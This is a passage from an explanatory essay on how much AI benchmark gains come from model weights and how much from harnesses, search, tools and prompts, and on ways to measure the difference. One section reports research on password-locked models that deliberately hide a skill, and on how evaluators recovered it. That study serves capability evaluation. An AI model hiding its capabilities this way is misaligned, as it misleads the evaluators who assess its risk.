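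The two men therefore agree on more than their exchange suggests, and the benchmark results bear on their remaining disagreement. ARC Prize estimated that beating the benchmark by brute force, with no AI at all, would take over 100 million programs per puzzle. GPT-4o's 8,000 programs solved only half the puzzles, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the weights removed most of the search. Brute-force methods also tend to use a small programming language that people designed for such grids, which rules out many useless programs in advance. The weights look less impressive when computation is taken into account. The competition's report found that guided search didn't decisively beat brute force, as both scored in the 40% range on comparable computing budgets, probably because a language model uses far more computation to write a program than simple enumeration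 does.

Neither number settles the dispute about learning. Greenblatt's argument shows that GPT-4o's guesses depended on the puzzle in a useful way, which refutes the claim that the model contributed nothing new at run time. It doesn't show that GPT-4o could have solved the puzzles without a way to test its guesses, and the 9% suggests that it mostly couldn't. Greenblatt also came up with the plan of writing programs, testing them and repairing the best, and spent about six days building the harness.

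Later systems have scored much higher. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists one that reached 79.6% on the same benchmark with xAI's Grok-4 by refining instructions in English instead of Python. Another reached 77.1% at an estimated $2.56 per puzzle by searching for programs. On the harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, they scored only 29.4% and 26.0% respectively. The paper also lists a network with only seven million parameters that scores 45% on the original benchmark, close to Greenblatt's result and to the brute-force searches. Three approaches that rely on weights and search to very different degrees can therefore reach similar scores.

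### Proofs that the model checks itself

A mathematical proof comes with no example pairs to test it on. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) used the model itself as the checker. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets school students six very hard problems that require full proofs. A model first writes a solution. A second prompt tells the same model to act as an olympiad grader, quote each faulty passage and classify it as a critical error or a gap in the justification. The model then revises its proof, and the loop continues until a proof has passed the check five times.

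The pipeline solved five of the six problems from 2025 with each of three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The evaluation group MathArena had measured the same models at 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, choosing the best of 32 attempts at each problem. (Huang and Yang report a success rate of about 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%.) Since the baseline already included sampling and selection, these can't explain the further gain by themselves. Feedback, a stricter checker, better prompts and more computation could all have contributed, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

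Evidence from a second competition is stronger because someone other than the code's developers ran the test. MathArena tried the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university mathematics contest held after the code came out. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 human participants, while the model alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd.

Huang and Yang first gave Gemini hints on two of the olympiad problems, suggesting induction for one and analytic geometry for the other. They later solved both without hints by running the same code for longer. They conclude that the hints had saved computation rather than supplied a new ability. In the coverage formula, a hint raises p, and without it the harness needs a larger k. The pipeline failed on the sixth problem with all three models. Gemini's published attempt at it depends on a false claim about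 how tiles can lie on a grid. A loop like this can repair a promising idea, but it helps much less when the model almost never produces one.

The first version of Huang and Yang's paper covered only Gemini, and its title called that model "capable of winning gold". After adding the other two models, they changed the title to credit the "model-agnostic" pipeline. But they still describe the pipeline as converting the models' "latent capabilities" into sound proofs, which places the capability in the weights.

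Both titles are defensible. Once the hints were gone, the mathematics came from the weights, since the same model wrote the proofs and found the errors. But one set of instructions produced large gains for models from three companies, so it deserves credit as a general method. "Model-agnostic" is too strong, though, because all three were among the best models of 2025, and a weak model probably couldn't find the proofs or the mistakes in them.

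That July, Google DeepMind (2025) also announced a gold-medal result from an advanced version of Gemini with its Deep Think reasoning system. Huang and Yang could not use Deep Think in their automated pipeline, and their result matters partly because it came from models that were already available.

Since then, developers have trained parts of the loop into the weights. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes DeepSeekMath-V2, for which DeepSeek trained models to write proofs, check them and check the checking. Aletheia, an agent based on Gemini Deep Think, has parts that generate, verify and revise solutions, and it has moved from olympiad problems to research mathematics. Systems can also do well without revision. Nomos got top results on the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates by generating solutions in parallel, scoring them and combining them, with no feedback to the model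 on its errors.

### Varying p, k and the checker

To find where a gain from sampling comes from, an evaluator can measure the average success rate of a single attempt and the coverage, which is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. Suppose single attempts succeed 10% of the time, coverage over 50 attempts is 60%, and the system's final answers are right on 35% of the problems. The selector has then gained half of the 50 percentage points available. A better selector could gain up to 25 more points from the same attempts, but going beyond 60% would take more samples, better prompts or better weights.

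The evaluator can then swap in weaker weights while keeping k and the checker fixed. If the system still scores well, the original weights contributed little to the score, as when UNIFORM makes a million guesses at a sum. If the score falls sharply, the original weights were narrowing down the possible answers. Plotting the score against k also helps. A model that succeeds within ten attempts has most of what the task requires, while one that needs a million may be doing little better than chance, depending on how many answers are possible.

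Finally, the evaluator should ask where the checker's knowledge comes from. If the same weights do the checking, as in the olympiad pipeline, a defender of the weights view can credit them with both producing and recognising right answers. Example pairs and the rules of a game are part of the task, so any solver may use them, but an answer key exists only in the test. For software repairs, the success rate depends heavily on the user's own tests. With DeepSeek's 250 attempts per issue, a developer whose tests reliably recognise a correct repair would fix 56% of the issues, while one who has to pick at random would fix about 16%.

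## Tools, instructions and strategy supplied from outside

Some harnesses tell the model how to approach a task, give it programs that do part of the work, or answer questions without running the model. Gains from these harnesses are harder to explain on the weights view than gains from retained reasoning or repeated sampling, because the harness may have supplied the ability.

### Preserving, supplying and computing

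Wu distinguishes three things an outside resource can do for a model. It can preserve something the model produced, supply a finished representation such as a map or a rule, or do part of the reasoning that leads to the result.

Suppose a model has to multiply two six-digit numbers. With a notepad, the model works out each partial product, and the harness puts these back into the context when the model needs to add them up. All the arithmetic comes from the weights. A written guide to long multiplication supplies a finished representation, a method that someone else devised. Following the guide correctly shows that the model's weights can carry out the steps, but not that the model could have devised the method. A calculator does part of the reasoning, so the model only has to recognise that the problem calls for multiplication and copy the numbers into a request.

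Tools, instructions or a strategy supplied from outside might each raise accuracy from, say, 12% to 90%. The gains would be equal but would justify different claims about the weights. Wu warns that an evaluator cannot tell from a difference in scores alone which kind of help produced it, and so has to look at what the harness gave the model.

How to classify a resource also depends on where its contents came from. A notepad full of another model's notes is really a guide. A guide to long multiplication may supply nothing new, since the method was in nearly every language model's training data and the guide may only serve as a reminder. A guide to a game invented last month can't be a reminder, because the game is too new to have been in the training data.

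### The Duke harness and ARC's rule

Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses for three of its public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. A team at Duke University wrote one that let the model search its earlier moves with Python code. With it, the model solved all three games in about as many moves as people need. ARC Prize then ran the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the Duke harness and 0% without it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% either way.

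*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the performance of specially engineered harnesses does not carry over from games their designers have seen to games they haven't. These two results don't support that conclusion, because TR87 was not one of the three development games either, so the harness carried over to one unfamiliar game but not to another. The 97.1% score does show that Opus 4.6 could read the boards and reply in the required format, so its 0% without the harness had some other cause.

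ARC Prize keeps such harnesses off its official leaderboard mainly because it wants to measure how well a system handles problems that nobody prepared it for, like a human tester seeing a game for the first time. This reason doesn't depend on the Duke test. If someone who knows the games writes a strategy into the harness, or even chooses which tools to include, the score partly measures that person's intelligence. To show how far this can go, ARC Prize released a "harness" that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves.

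ARC Prize applies the rule to weights as well, and objects to training a model on large numbers of imitation ARC-AGI-3 games. Such preparation can also happen by accident. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the earlier ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which encode colours as digits, the model correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta in its reasoning, although the prompt did not explain the code. The rule therefore separates general preparation from preparation aimed at the test, and either kind can be in the weights or in the harness.

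Hand-built help can also make results worse. The first milestone winner in ARC Prize's 2026 competition, which uses hidden games, was Tufa Labs, which ran an open model with 27 billion parameters in a code-writing loop similar to Duke's. According to ARC Prize's announcement of the winners, the team found that hand-crafted tools hurt the model and that letting it improvise worked better. The third-placed entry got its best score with all its extra machinery switched off.

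### Tools that a model builds for itself

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later harness from the Duke team that leaves most of the strategy to the model. After every move, the harness adds the model's plan, its action and the resulting board to a log file. The log can grow to 320,000 lines, far too long to read in full, so the model queries it with text search and with Python programs that it writes itself. The instructions are only about 30 lines long and include some general hints, such as that most games limit the number of steps, but nothing about any particular game.

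In a game called m0r0, the player moves two blocks through a maze. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that predicted the effect of each move, then used it to search for a solution and found routes of more than 50 moves. GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log. ARC Prize saw similar behaviour when it ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra began with `maze_solver.py`, added `combat_solver.py` and `patrol_solver.py`, and wrote another script to compare its predictions with the actual results. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools because its human testers could not run code.

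Astra designed these tools itself. Its weights produced the description of patrols in `patrol_solver.py`, using what Astra had seen of the game. But Python runs the program, and that can be a large part of the job. In a maze with 200 open cells, two blocks can be in up to 40,000 combinations of positions, and the interpreter can check them all without error. GPT-5.5's result on m0r0 is therefore good evidence that it can work out a game's rules and turn them into a search problem, but not that it can plan 50 moves ahead without running code. Astra evidently depended less on such tools, since it reached 99.9% on the semi-private games in a harness that gave it no code interpreter.

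WorldModeler, a rival harness, gives the model helper scripts, pictures of the board, and roughly 600 lines of instructions to write a simulator of each game and keep it up to date. GPT-5.5 scored 45.1% on the public games with WorldModeler and 41.2% (±3.5 points) with PRO-LONG. The extra guidance therefore made little difference to a model that often wrote simulators without being told to.

*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, by the developers of the Strands Agents software kit, goes further. They used the PRO-LONG design with Claude Opus 5, which wrote 734 scripts across 25 games. They compare the 99.95% with Opus 5's 30.16% and conclude that a lot of intelligence goes unused without a harness. The comparison is unreliable because the 99.95% appears to come from the public games, of which there are 25, while the 30.16% comes from the semi-private ones.

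Whether a tool counts as a model's own also depends on which model is using it. If someone put `patrol_solver.py` in a harness for a weaker model, that model would be getting a finished solution from outside.

### Harnesses that stronger models write for weaker ones

Qian, Zhao and colleagues tested this kind of help on a large scale in *AI4AI at Test-Time* (August 2026). They gave a "builder" model 195 questions with answers, a way to call a weaker "target" model, and freedom to write any harness around it. The target's weights stayed fixed. The questions came from four collections of theory-of-mind problems, which ask what the characters in a story believe or want. A person then ran the finished harness on 3,900 questions. The published counts suggest that these included the original 195, but scores on the full set were only about two points lower than on the 195, so there was little overfitting.

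GPT-5.4-mini was the target in 57 of the 72 runs, and its score rose in every one. It scored 48.8% without a harness and 76.3% on average with one. The best harness, written by GPT-5.5, raised its score to 91.2%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a harness.

The best harnesses answered most of the questions in ordinary code, without calling the target model, GPT-5.4-mini. For example, if a story states that Ana did not see her brother move the keys, a program can detect that phrase and choose the answer in which Ana looks in the old place. Harnesses that answered more questions this way tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72. Opus 4.7 wrote one that answered essentially all 3,900 in code and scored 87.9%. The target contributed almost nothing to that score, so it isn't evidence for the weights view that GPT-5.4-mini could reason about beliefs all along and needed only the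 right conditions.

This harness would meet some of the limits suggested earlier for H, the class of allowed harnesses. Opus 4.7 wrote it before seeing most of the test questions, and it is about 1,000 lines of code, not a table of answers. But the limit on tools that do all the work outside the network would rule it out.

Qian and colleagues nevertheless conclude that harnesses mainly recover "latent competence", which the target has but doesn't use reliably. They cite larger gains where the target had been doing worse. But a harness that ignored the target would produce the same pattern. If it always scored 87.9%, it would add 39 points to GPT-5.4-mini's score and 12 to that of the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 76.1% alone. The actual average gains with the same five builders were 26 and 11 points.

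Some of the improvement is probably elicitation. All 57 harnesses enforced an answer format, which can keep the scoring program from misreading correct answers. GPT-5.4-mini also averaged 68.1% with harnesses it wrote for itself. The labelled questions and the coding environment still came from outside, but no stronger model was involved, so this part of the gain is good evidence of what its weights can do with time to prepare. The rise from 68.1% to 91.2% depended on GPT-5.5's work.

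### Running the harness on unseen tasks

Evaluators often can't tell from a harness's code how much it contributes, so they need to test it. They can run it on tasks its designers had not seen, where tricks made for particular tasks should stop helping. If the Duke harness had contained only tricks for ls20, ft09 and vc33, Opus 4.6 should have stayed at 0% on TR87. The model scored 97.1%, so at least part of the harness was more general.

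Fox and colleagues also tried PRO-LONG on NetHack, a classic dungeon game and a much less similar task. GPT-5.6 played five games in a row, with or without a log that carried over from one game to the next. Its best progress score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. It had the same strategy tips in both cases, so the tips can't explain the difference.

A harness that passes this check is general, but the ability may still come from outside the weights. A calculator, for example, works on sums its makers never saw. Opus 4.7's code for belief stories also worked on thousands of new questions, with hardly any help from the target model.

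Failures are ambiguous too. Opus 4.6 could have scored 0% on BP35 because either its harness or its weights lacked something the game requires. Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, averaged 97.4% on the 25 public games with PRO-LONG, counting the better result where a game had two runs. Scores can't exceed 100%, so Fable 5 must have scored at least 35% on every game, including BP35. A model with newer weights could therefore make progress on BP35 in a similar harness. However, Fable 5 was released after the public games and may have been trained on them.

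A harness that helps a model on one task can hurt it on another. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning over long inputs, the coding harness OpenCode raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy at tracing a program's execution from 94% to 96%, but lowered its accuracy at finding pairs of equivalent programs from 44% to 0%. An evaluator who saw only the 0% would wrongly conclude that Sol could not do the task. Programming harnesses may also fit only one language. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) studied automatically developed harnesses and found that 20–40% of each was machinery specific to one language's ecosystem. A lower score in another language may therefore reflect missing machinery rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.

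### Putting a weaker model in the harness

If a harness supplies most of the ability, much weaker weights should do nearly as well in it as strong ones. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) describes a harness that an automated process refined using only a Qwen model. The researchers then ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, in the same harness.

| | Base harness | Refined harness |
|---|---|---|
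| Qwen | 29.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 93.6% |

On these tasks, the refined harness cut Gemini's lead over the Qwen model from 55.2 points to 15.6. The remaining gap still depended on the weights, partly because Gemini made better use of the harness. Gemini used one of the added procedures, a recipe for calculations, in 94.2% of its runs, while the Qwen model rarely used it.

This check can mislead if the replacement model is too weak to operate the harness. *Beyond the Model* (2026), a comparison of harnesses for repairing software, suggests that models below some threshold of ability can't reliably use a complex harness, while strong models solve many problems with a simple one. If an evaluator chose a replacement below that threshold, its score would collapse, and the stronger model's success would seem to come entirely from its weights. In an extreme case, a model with random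 weights would fail at arithmetic because it can't send a valid request to a calculator, even if the calculator does all the arithmetic for the stronger model.

Similar scores can be just as misleading. On *LongHarness Bench*, the open model GLM-5.3 scored 42.5% with a harness called mini-SWE-agent, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40.5% with one called OpenCode. Without a harness, GLM-5.3 scored 9.5% and Sol scored 60%, so mini-SWE-agent raised GLM-5.3's score while OpenCode lowered Sol's. The evaluator needs scores for both models with and without the same harness.

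Trying several replacement models also helps, because a harness may suit one model's habits. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) develops harnesses for fixing security flaws. One tuned for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points but raised Gemma-4-31B's by 24.5 points. The paper attributes the gain to general repair procedures that Gemma lacked. Testing only one of these replacements could have suggested either that the harness was useless to other models or that it supplied a lot of skill. In *MemoHarness* (2026), by contrast, a harness developed with GPT-5.3-Codex improved all six other models tested, by 3.8 to 23.3 points.

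### Removing one component at a time

An evaluator can find out which part of a harness matters by removing one component and rerunning the test with everything else unchanged. Fox and colleagues did this to PRO-LONG with GPT-5.5 on the public games. The full harness scored 41.2%. Without the tools for writing and editing files, it scored 38.3%. Removing Python as well lowered the score to 27.2%, and removing text search too, so that the model could only open and read the log, lowered it to 23.1%. The largest drop, 11.1 points, came from removing Python, as one would expect if much of the harness's performance depended on the interpreter.

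They also tested the notes and scripts that the model saves for itself, by deleting all its files after every call.

| | Files kept | Files deleted |
|---|---|---|
| With the log | 41.2% | 40.7% |
| Without the log | 24.0% | 19.9% |

The model's own files seem to add half a point when the log is available, but they add about four points without it. The log makes the files largely redundant because the model can use it to work out again what it had saved. When two components can replace each other, removing only one at a time makes both look less useful than they are.

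Components that depend on each other cause the opposite error. Removing the log lowers the score by 17.2 points, and keeping it but removing every tool except reading lowers the score by 18.1. Adding these losses gives 35.3 of the 41.2 points, but probably counts much of the same gain twice. A long log is little use to a model that can't search it, and the search tools have much less to search without the log.

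Qian and colleagues compared harnesses that happened to use a technique with harnesses that didn't, whereas a proper removal test changes a single harness. The seven with an extra verification step scored 9.7 points lower on average than the rest. Those seven may have differed in other ways too, so this doesn't show that verification does harm, and the researchers warn that such comparisons are not strictly causal.

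Even a clean removal test shows only that the system needed a component, not that the component had the skill. Wu argues that a model that fails without memory may still have the ability but lack something it needs to use it. Without the log, GPT-5.5's average on m0r0 fell from 100% to 34.2%. But the log held only boards, moves and the model's own plans, and GPT-5.5 wrote the program that found the routes.

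## How much information it takes to draw a skill out of the weights

In experiments by Qian and colleagues, Opus 4.7 wrote about a thousand lines of code to raise GPT-5.4-mini's score on questions about beliefs. The prompt "let's think step by step" also raises many models' scores, but it is only five words long. A thousand lines of code can contain nearly everything a task requires, while five words can't contain much arithmetic or logic, so a model that improves after reading them must already have had most of the skill in its weights. Researchers have used this comparison to measure how much of a skill was in the weights by how little outside information is needed to bring it out.

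### Counting what the harness adds

The description length of something is the number of bits in the shortest message that would let a receiver reconstruct it. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) gives two rough rates for English. One is 10 bits per word for a controlled vocabulary of 875 words, since ten yes-or-no questions can identify one item among 1,024. The other is one bit per character, because good language models predict ordinary text well enough to compress it to that rate.

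Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, apply description length to whole tasks. For a task T, a target score δ and weights w, they define a quantity that can be written as

L(T, δ | w) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it has access to w.

The program can include a prompt, training examples, or a small file of changes to the weights. The score is an average over every possible question in the task, so the result on one test is only an estimate of it. Nobody can compute L exactly, but any program that reaches the target gives an upper limit on it.

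In a hypothetical test, a model answers 5,000 arithmetic questions in a fixed order, and each answer is a whole number below 1,000. At 10 bits per word and 10 bits per answer, the additions compare as follows.

| Added text | Rough length | Score on the test | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 30% | 30% |
| Five-word prompt | 50 bits | 60% | 60% |
| 2,000-word guide | 20,000 bits | 75% | 75% |
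| Answer key | 50,000 bits | 100% | 30% |

The prompt raises the score by 30 points using fewer than two bits per point, so nearly all of that skill was in the weights. The guide adds 15 more points, using about 1,330 bits per point. It may have taught the model a method or only reminded it of one, and 20,000 bits is enough for either. The answer key does not raise the score on new questions, so it doesn't count as a solution under the definition. A limit on length alone would not exclude it, because an answer key for a 1,000-question test would be only half as long as the guide.

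### Skills that researchers hid on purpose

To test whether a small amount of information is enough to bring out an existing skill, researchers need a model whose hidden skills they know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), training each one to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model when it didn't. For programming, they locked a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model so that, without the password, it wrote code about as badly as the far smaller Pythia-1B.

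The password is a very short program for bringing out the skill, but even a short program can be almost impossible to find. Ten random lower-case letters carry only 47 bits, yet an evaluator who had to guess them would face about 10¹⁴ possibilities. Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether further training could bring out the skill without the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, it took a few hundred demonstrations. The difference is smaller when measured in bits. A choice among four letters carries two bits, so 300 answers carry 600 bits, about as much as one 600-character program at one bit per character.

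Two further results suggest that the training supplied very little of the skill. Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked other subjects, even when each had its own password. When the researchers trained the locked models on answers from the weak model, scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Those answers were no better than what the locked models already produced, so the improvement is very unlikely to have come from them.

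The researchers also trained the model without demonstrations, by grading its own attempts and using the grades as feedback. This reinforcement learning worked well for code, but poorly for mathematics when the model was imitating Pythia-1B, because it then produced too few correct solutions to reinforce.

These locks may be easier to open than natural ones. In a small-scale test, models locked from the start of their training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. In *The Elicitation Game*, a later study that used a more robust lock, prompts could still bring out the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions, but only further training could do so on a programming task. An evaluator who tries only prompts may therefore greatly overestimate how much outside information a skill requires.

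### Telling elicitation from teaching

For an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance whether training brings out an existing skill or teaches a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much a model learns from its training examples.

They imagine that Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, using the model's predictions to compress them. An answer to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so expected answers are cheap and surprising ones expensive. After each answer, Alice and Bob train their copies on it in exactly the same way. The excess description length is the total cost of the n answers minus the cost of n new answers under the final model:

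EDL = Σ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) − n × (average cost of a new answer),

where pᵢ₋₁ is the prediction of the model after i − 1 examples.

Suppose a model is trained on 100 questions with four options each. While it is guessing, each answer takes 2 bits to encode. If it learns the task after five examples and each later answer takes 0.2 bits, the total is 10 + 19 = 29 bits. Encoding 100 new answers with the final model would take 20 bits, so the EDL is the difference, 9 bits. A second model that needs 60 examples to reach the same level takes 128 bits, for an EDL of 108 bits. Both models end up equally good, but the second learned twelve times as much from the examples. If the answers are random, the EDL stays near zero however long the training lasts, because memorised answers don't help with new questions.

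A single example can be enough because it may only have to select among things the model can already do. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model could reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example shows which kind of reply the user wants.

Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model a skill beforehand, such as multiplication in a different notation, cut the information it needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This intervention is the strongest evidence that EDL reflects what the weights already contain. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, finds that a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large share of a model's best performance.

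Another approach limits how many parameters training may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trained only a randomly chosen subset. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 1,600 bits.

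The number of parameters needed also depends on whether the skill is new. Small trained add-ons, called adapters, fall behind full fine-tuning when they have to absorb too much information per parameter. According to Donoway and colleagues, the limit is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for eliciting a skill the model already has, and more than 1 bit for teaching it a new one. They have no theoretical explanation for these thresholds. EDL also changes with the training method, even for the same weights and data, so comparing models requires training them with the same method.

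### Kilobytes for most of the score

Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs for three open models (SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B) as they were at the end of the first stage of training. Some programs contained a prompt, some contained examples that the model trained on before answering, and some contained an adapter. The researchers used the model itself to compress the prompts and examples, as Alice does.

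On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the unadapted models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3 32B to 72.2%. If this was a prompting program, the Python script for the prompting methods took up 3,704 of those bits, and the compressed prompt took up about 650. Olmo3 32B's weights, at 16 bits each, take up about 5 × 10¹¹ bits.

The remaining points took far more information. To reach 78.4%, the researchers needed a program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a single photograph. The first 42 or more points took at most about 100 bits each, while the next six took nearly 200,000 each. How much of the skill was in the weights therefore depends on the target score. At 72%, nearly all of it was. Above that, the longer program may have taught the model something, or there may be a shorter program that nobody has found.

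The same search on Olmo3 7B shows how much of the result depends on the weights. With random weights, the best program scored 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% after pre-training, the long first phase of training. Reaching 67.6% took a program of about 5 million bits. After the later rounds of training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits had little effect on the score.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes the skill available and later training reduces the information needed to bring it out. But the later training included practice problems from GSM8K, so it may also have taught part of the skill.

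### Thirteen trained numbers

An even smaller addition appears in the work of Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. A common kind of adapter, LoRA, trains about 2.5 million numbers at its smallest setting on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026). Morris and colleagues' version, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W to

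W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from W itself and describe the directions in which it has the most effect. The matrices P are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v, which all the weight matrices can share. Each v shifts a huge number of weights at once, in a pattern fixed beforehand. Thirteen of these numbers at 16 bits each take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

The researchers trained the 13 numbers by reinforcement learning on 7,500 school mathematics problems, with four attempts at each problem in each of three rounds. If a grader marks each attempt right or wrong, training provides at most 90,000 bits of feedback, and the result has to fit into the 208 bits that the 13 numbers occupy. The model's score on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same numbers to imitate written solutions raised the score to only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation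 wastes space because the model has to fit every detail of a solution's wording, whereas a reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

The size of the gain is uncertain. A results table in the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, not 76%, and at 91.8% after training 13 parameters on harder problems, a gain of less than four points. Harder tests give better evidence. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters trained and to 55.2% with full training, so training 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the full gain. However, the untrained and fully trained scores in that table come from another research group, and differences in how the two groups ran the tests may account for part of the gap.

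Morris and colleagues theorize that the knowledge was already in the weights and only the style had to change, for instance to longer answers. In their results, Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well, and Qwen's pre-training may have included similar problems. If so, the 13 trained parameters may have partly helped Qwen recall familiar solutions. Recall also uses what the weights contain, but it is a different skill from reasoning about new problems.

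### What a bit count leaves out

A short program can start a very long computation. Given an impossible amount of time, a few lines of code could play perfect chess by following every possible game to its end. Similarly, if 13 numbers make a model write longer answers, part of the gain comes from the extra steps. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so doubling the time adds one bit. The token budget that already limits H is a simpler remedy.

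A checker that chooses among many answers adds information that isn't counted in the length of its code. Picking one of 250 attempts can add up to 8 bits per question, or 4,000 bits over 500 questions. When UNIFORM guesses at random from 100,000 tokens, the checker contributes about 17 bits per one-token answer, which is all the information in the answer.

Tools can also hide information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count all Python libraries as free because real programs use them without rewriting them, but they point out that someone could abuse this rule by putting an entire solution into a library and importing it in one line. Switching to another general-purpose programming language provably changes the shortest length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the task, but that constant can be as large as an interpreter for the other language, which may run to millions of bits.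 A constant that large would outweigh a difference between 4,000 and 20,000 bits, so lengths are comparable only if everyone uses the same language and the same free software.

Drawing out a skill with little information also does not prove that training taught nothing new. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then tested them on problems that chained two to five operations. The models' success rate on whole problems closely followed the product of their success rates on each step. If training raised the success rate on each of five steps from 30% to 70%, success on the whole problem would rise from 0.24% to 17%.

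Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, while other researchers would say that the training only made existing skills more reliable. Picking out a correct solution takes log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability that a sampled solution is correct. In this example, the number falls from 8.7 to 2.6. The bit count describes the change precisely but doesn't settle the disagreement, because both sides can accept it.

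### Prompts that work like weights

These measurements all treat the weights as given and the prompt as an addition, but several techniques blur that distinction. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. In prefix tuning, which Xiang Lisa Li and Percy Liang introduced in 2021, training leaves the weights frozen and adjusts a set of extra vectors, which the network processes as if they belonged to tokens placed before the user's text. These vectors need not correspond to real words. They are positioned like a prompt but learned through training, as weights are.

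*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) does something similar with a single invented word. Adding "~kidmode" to a request produces an explanation suitable for a child. Training the word means adjusting 4,096 numbers, even though it looks like a very short prompt. At 16 bits each, those numbers could store about 65,000 bits, more than three times the size of the 2,000-word guide. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* classes the training of such "soft prompts" as fine-tuning.

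Even an ordinary prompt can have the same effect as a change to the weights, as Dherin and colleagues showed in 2025. In each block of a transformer, the attention step first combines information from the context into a vector for the current token. A weight matrix W then multiplies that vector. Let a be the vector without the prompt and a + d the vector with it. Then

W(a + d) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / (aᵀa).

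Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, since aᵀa cancels and leaves Wa + Wd. The block's next step therefore receives the same numbers whether we keep the prompt or replace it by adding ΔW to the weights. ΔW is a very simple matrix, the product of one column and one row.

ΔW depends on a, and therefore on the current token. Take W = (3, 5), a = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1). With the prompt, the result is 8. Without it, changing W to (8, 5) also gives 8. But for a second token with a = (0, 1) and the same d, the prompt gives 10 while the changed weights give 5. The equation holds exactly for one token at a time, but doesn't by itself provide a fixed set of weights that could replace the prompt for every token.

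Researchers can capture much of a prompt's effect in a form that works for many inputs. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a method that can average the differences between a model's internal vectors with and without an instruction to reason step by step, then add the result to a model's internal vectors as it runs. They transferred such an average vector from a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters to one with 7 billion. The smaller model's score on a mathematics test rose from 8.0% to 20.1%, with no instruction in the prompt and no change to its weights.

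### Compiling a prompt into the weights

Context distillation trains a fixed change into a model's weights. One copy of the model, the teacher, gets a prompt before every question. A second copy, the student, gets only the question, and training adjusts its weights until its predictions match the teacher's. If this works, the student behaves as though it had read the prompt.

Suppose a developer distils the 2,000-word arithmetic guide into the weights, and the new weights score 75% with only the five-word prompt. The shortest known program for that score was 20,000 bits long with the old weights and is 50 bits long with the new ones. A user gets the same answers from the old weights with the guide as from the new weights without it. But an evaluator who looks only at which file holds the guide's information would say the skill is in the harness in the first case and in the weights in the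 second.

Joint training of weights and harness repeats this kind of transfer. A developer runs the model in a harness, trains the weights on the successful attempts, improves the harness to suit the new weights, and starts again. AlphaGo Zero's training did part of this. It repeatedly moved the gains from search into the network, but the search procedure stayed fixed.

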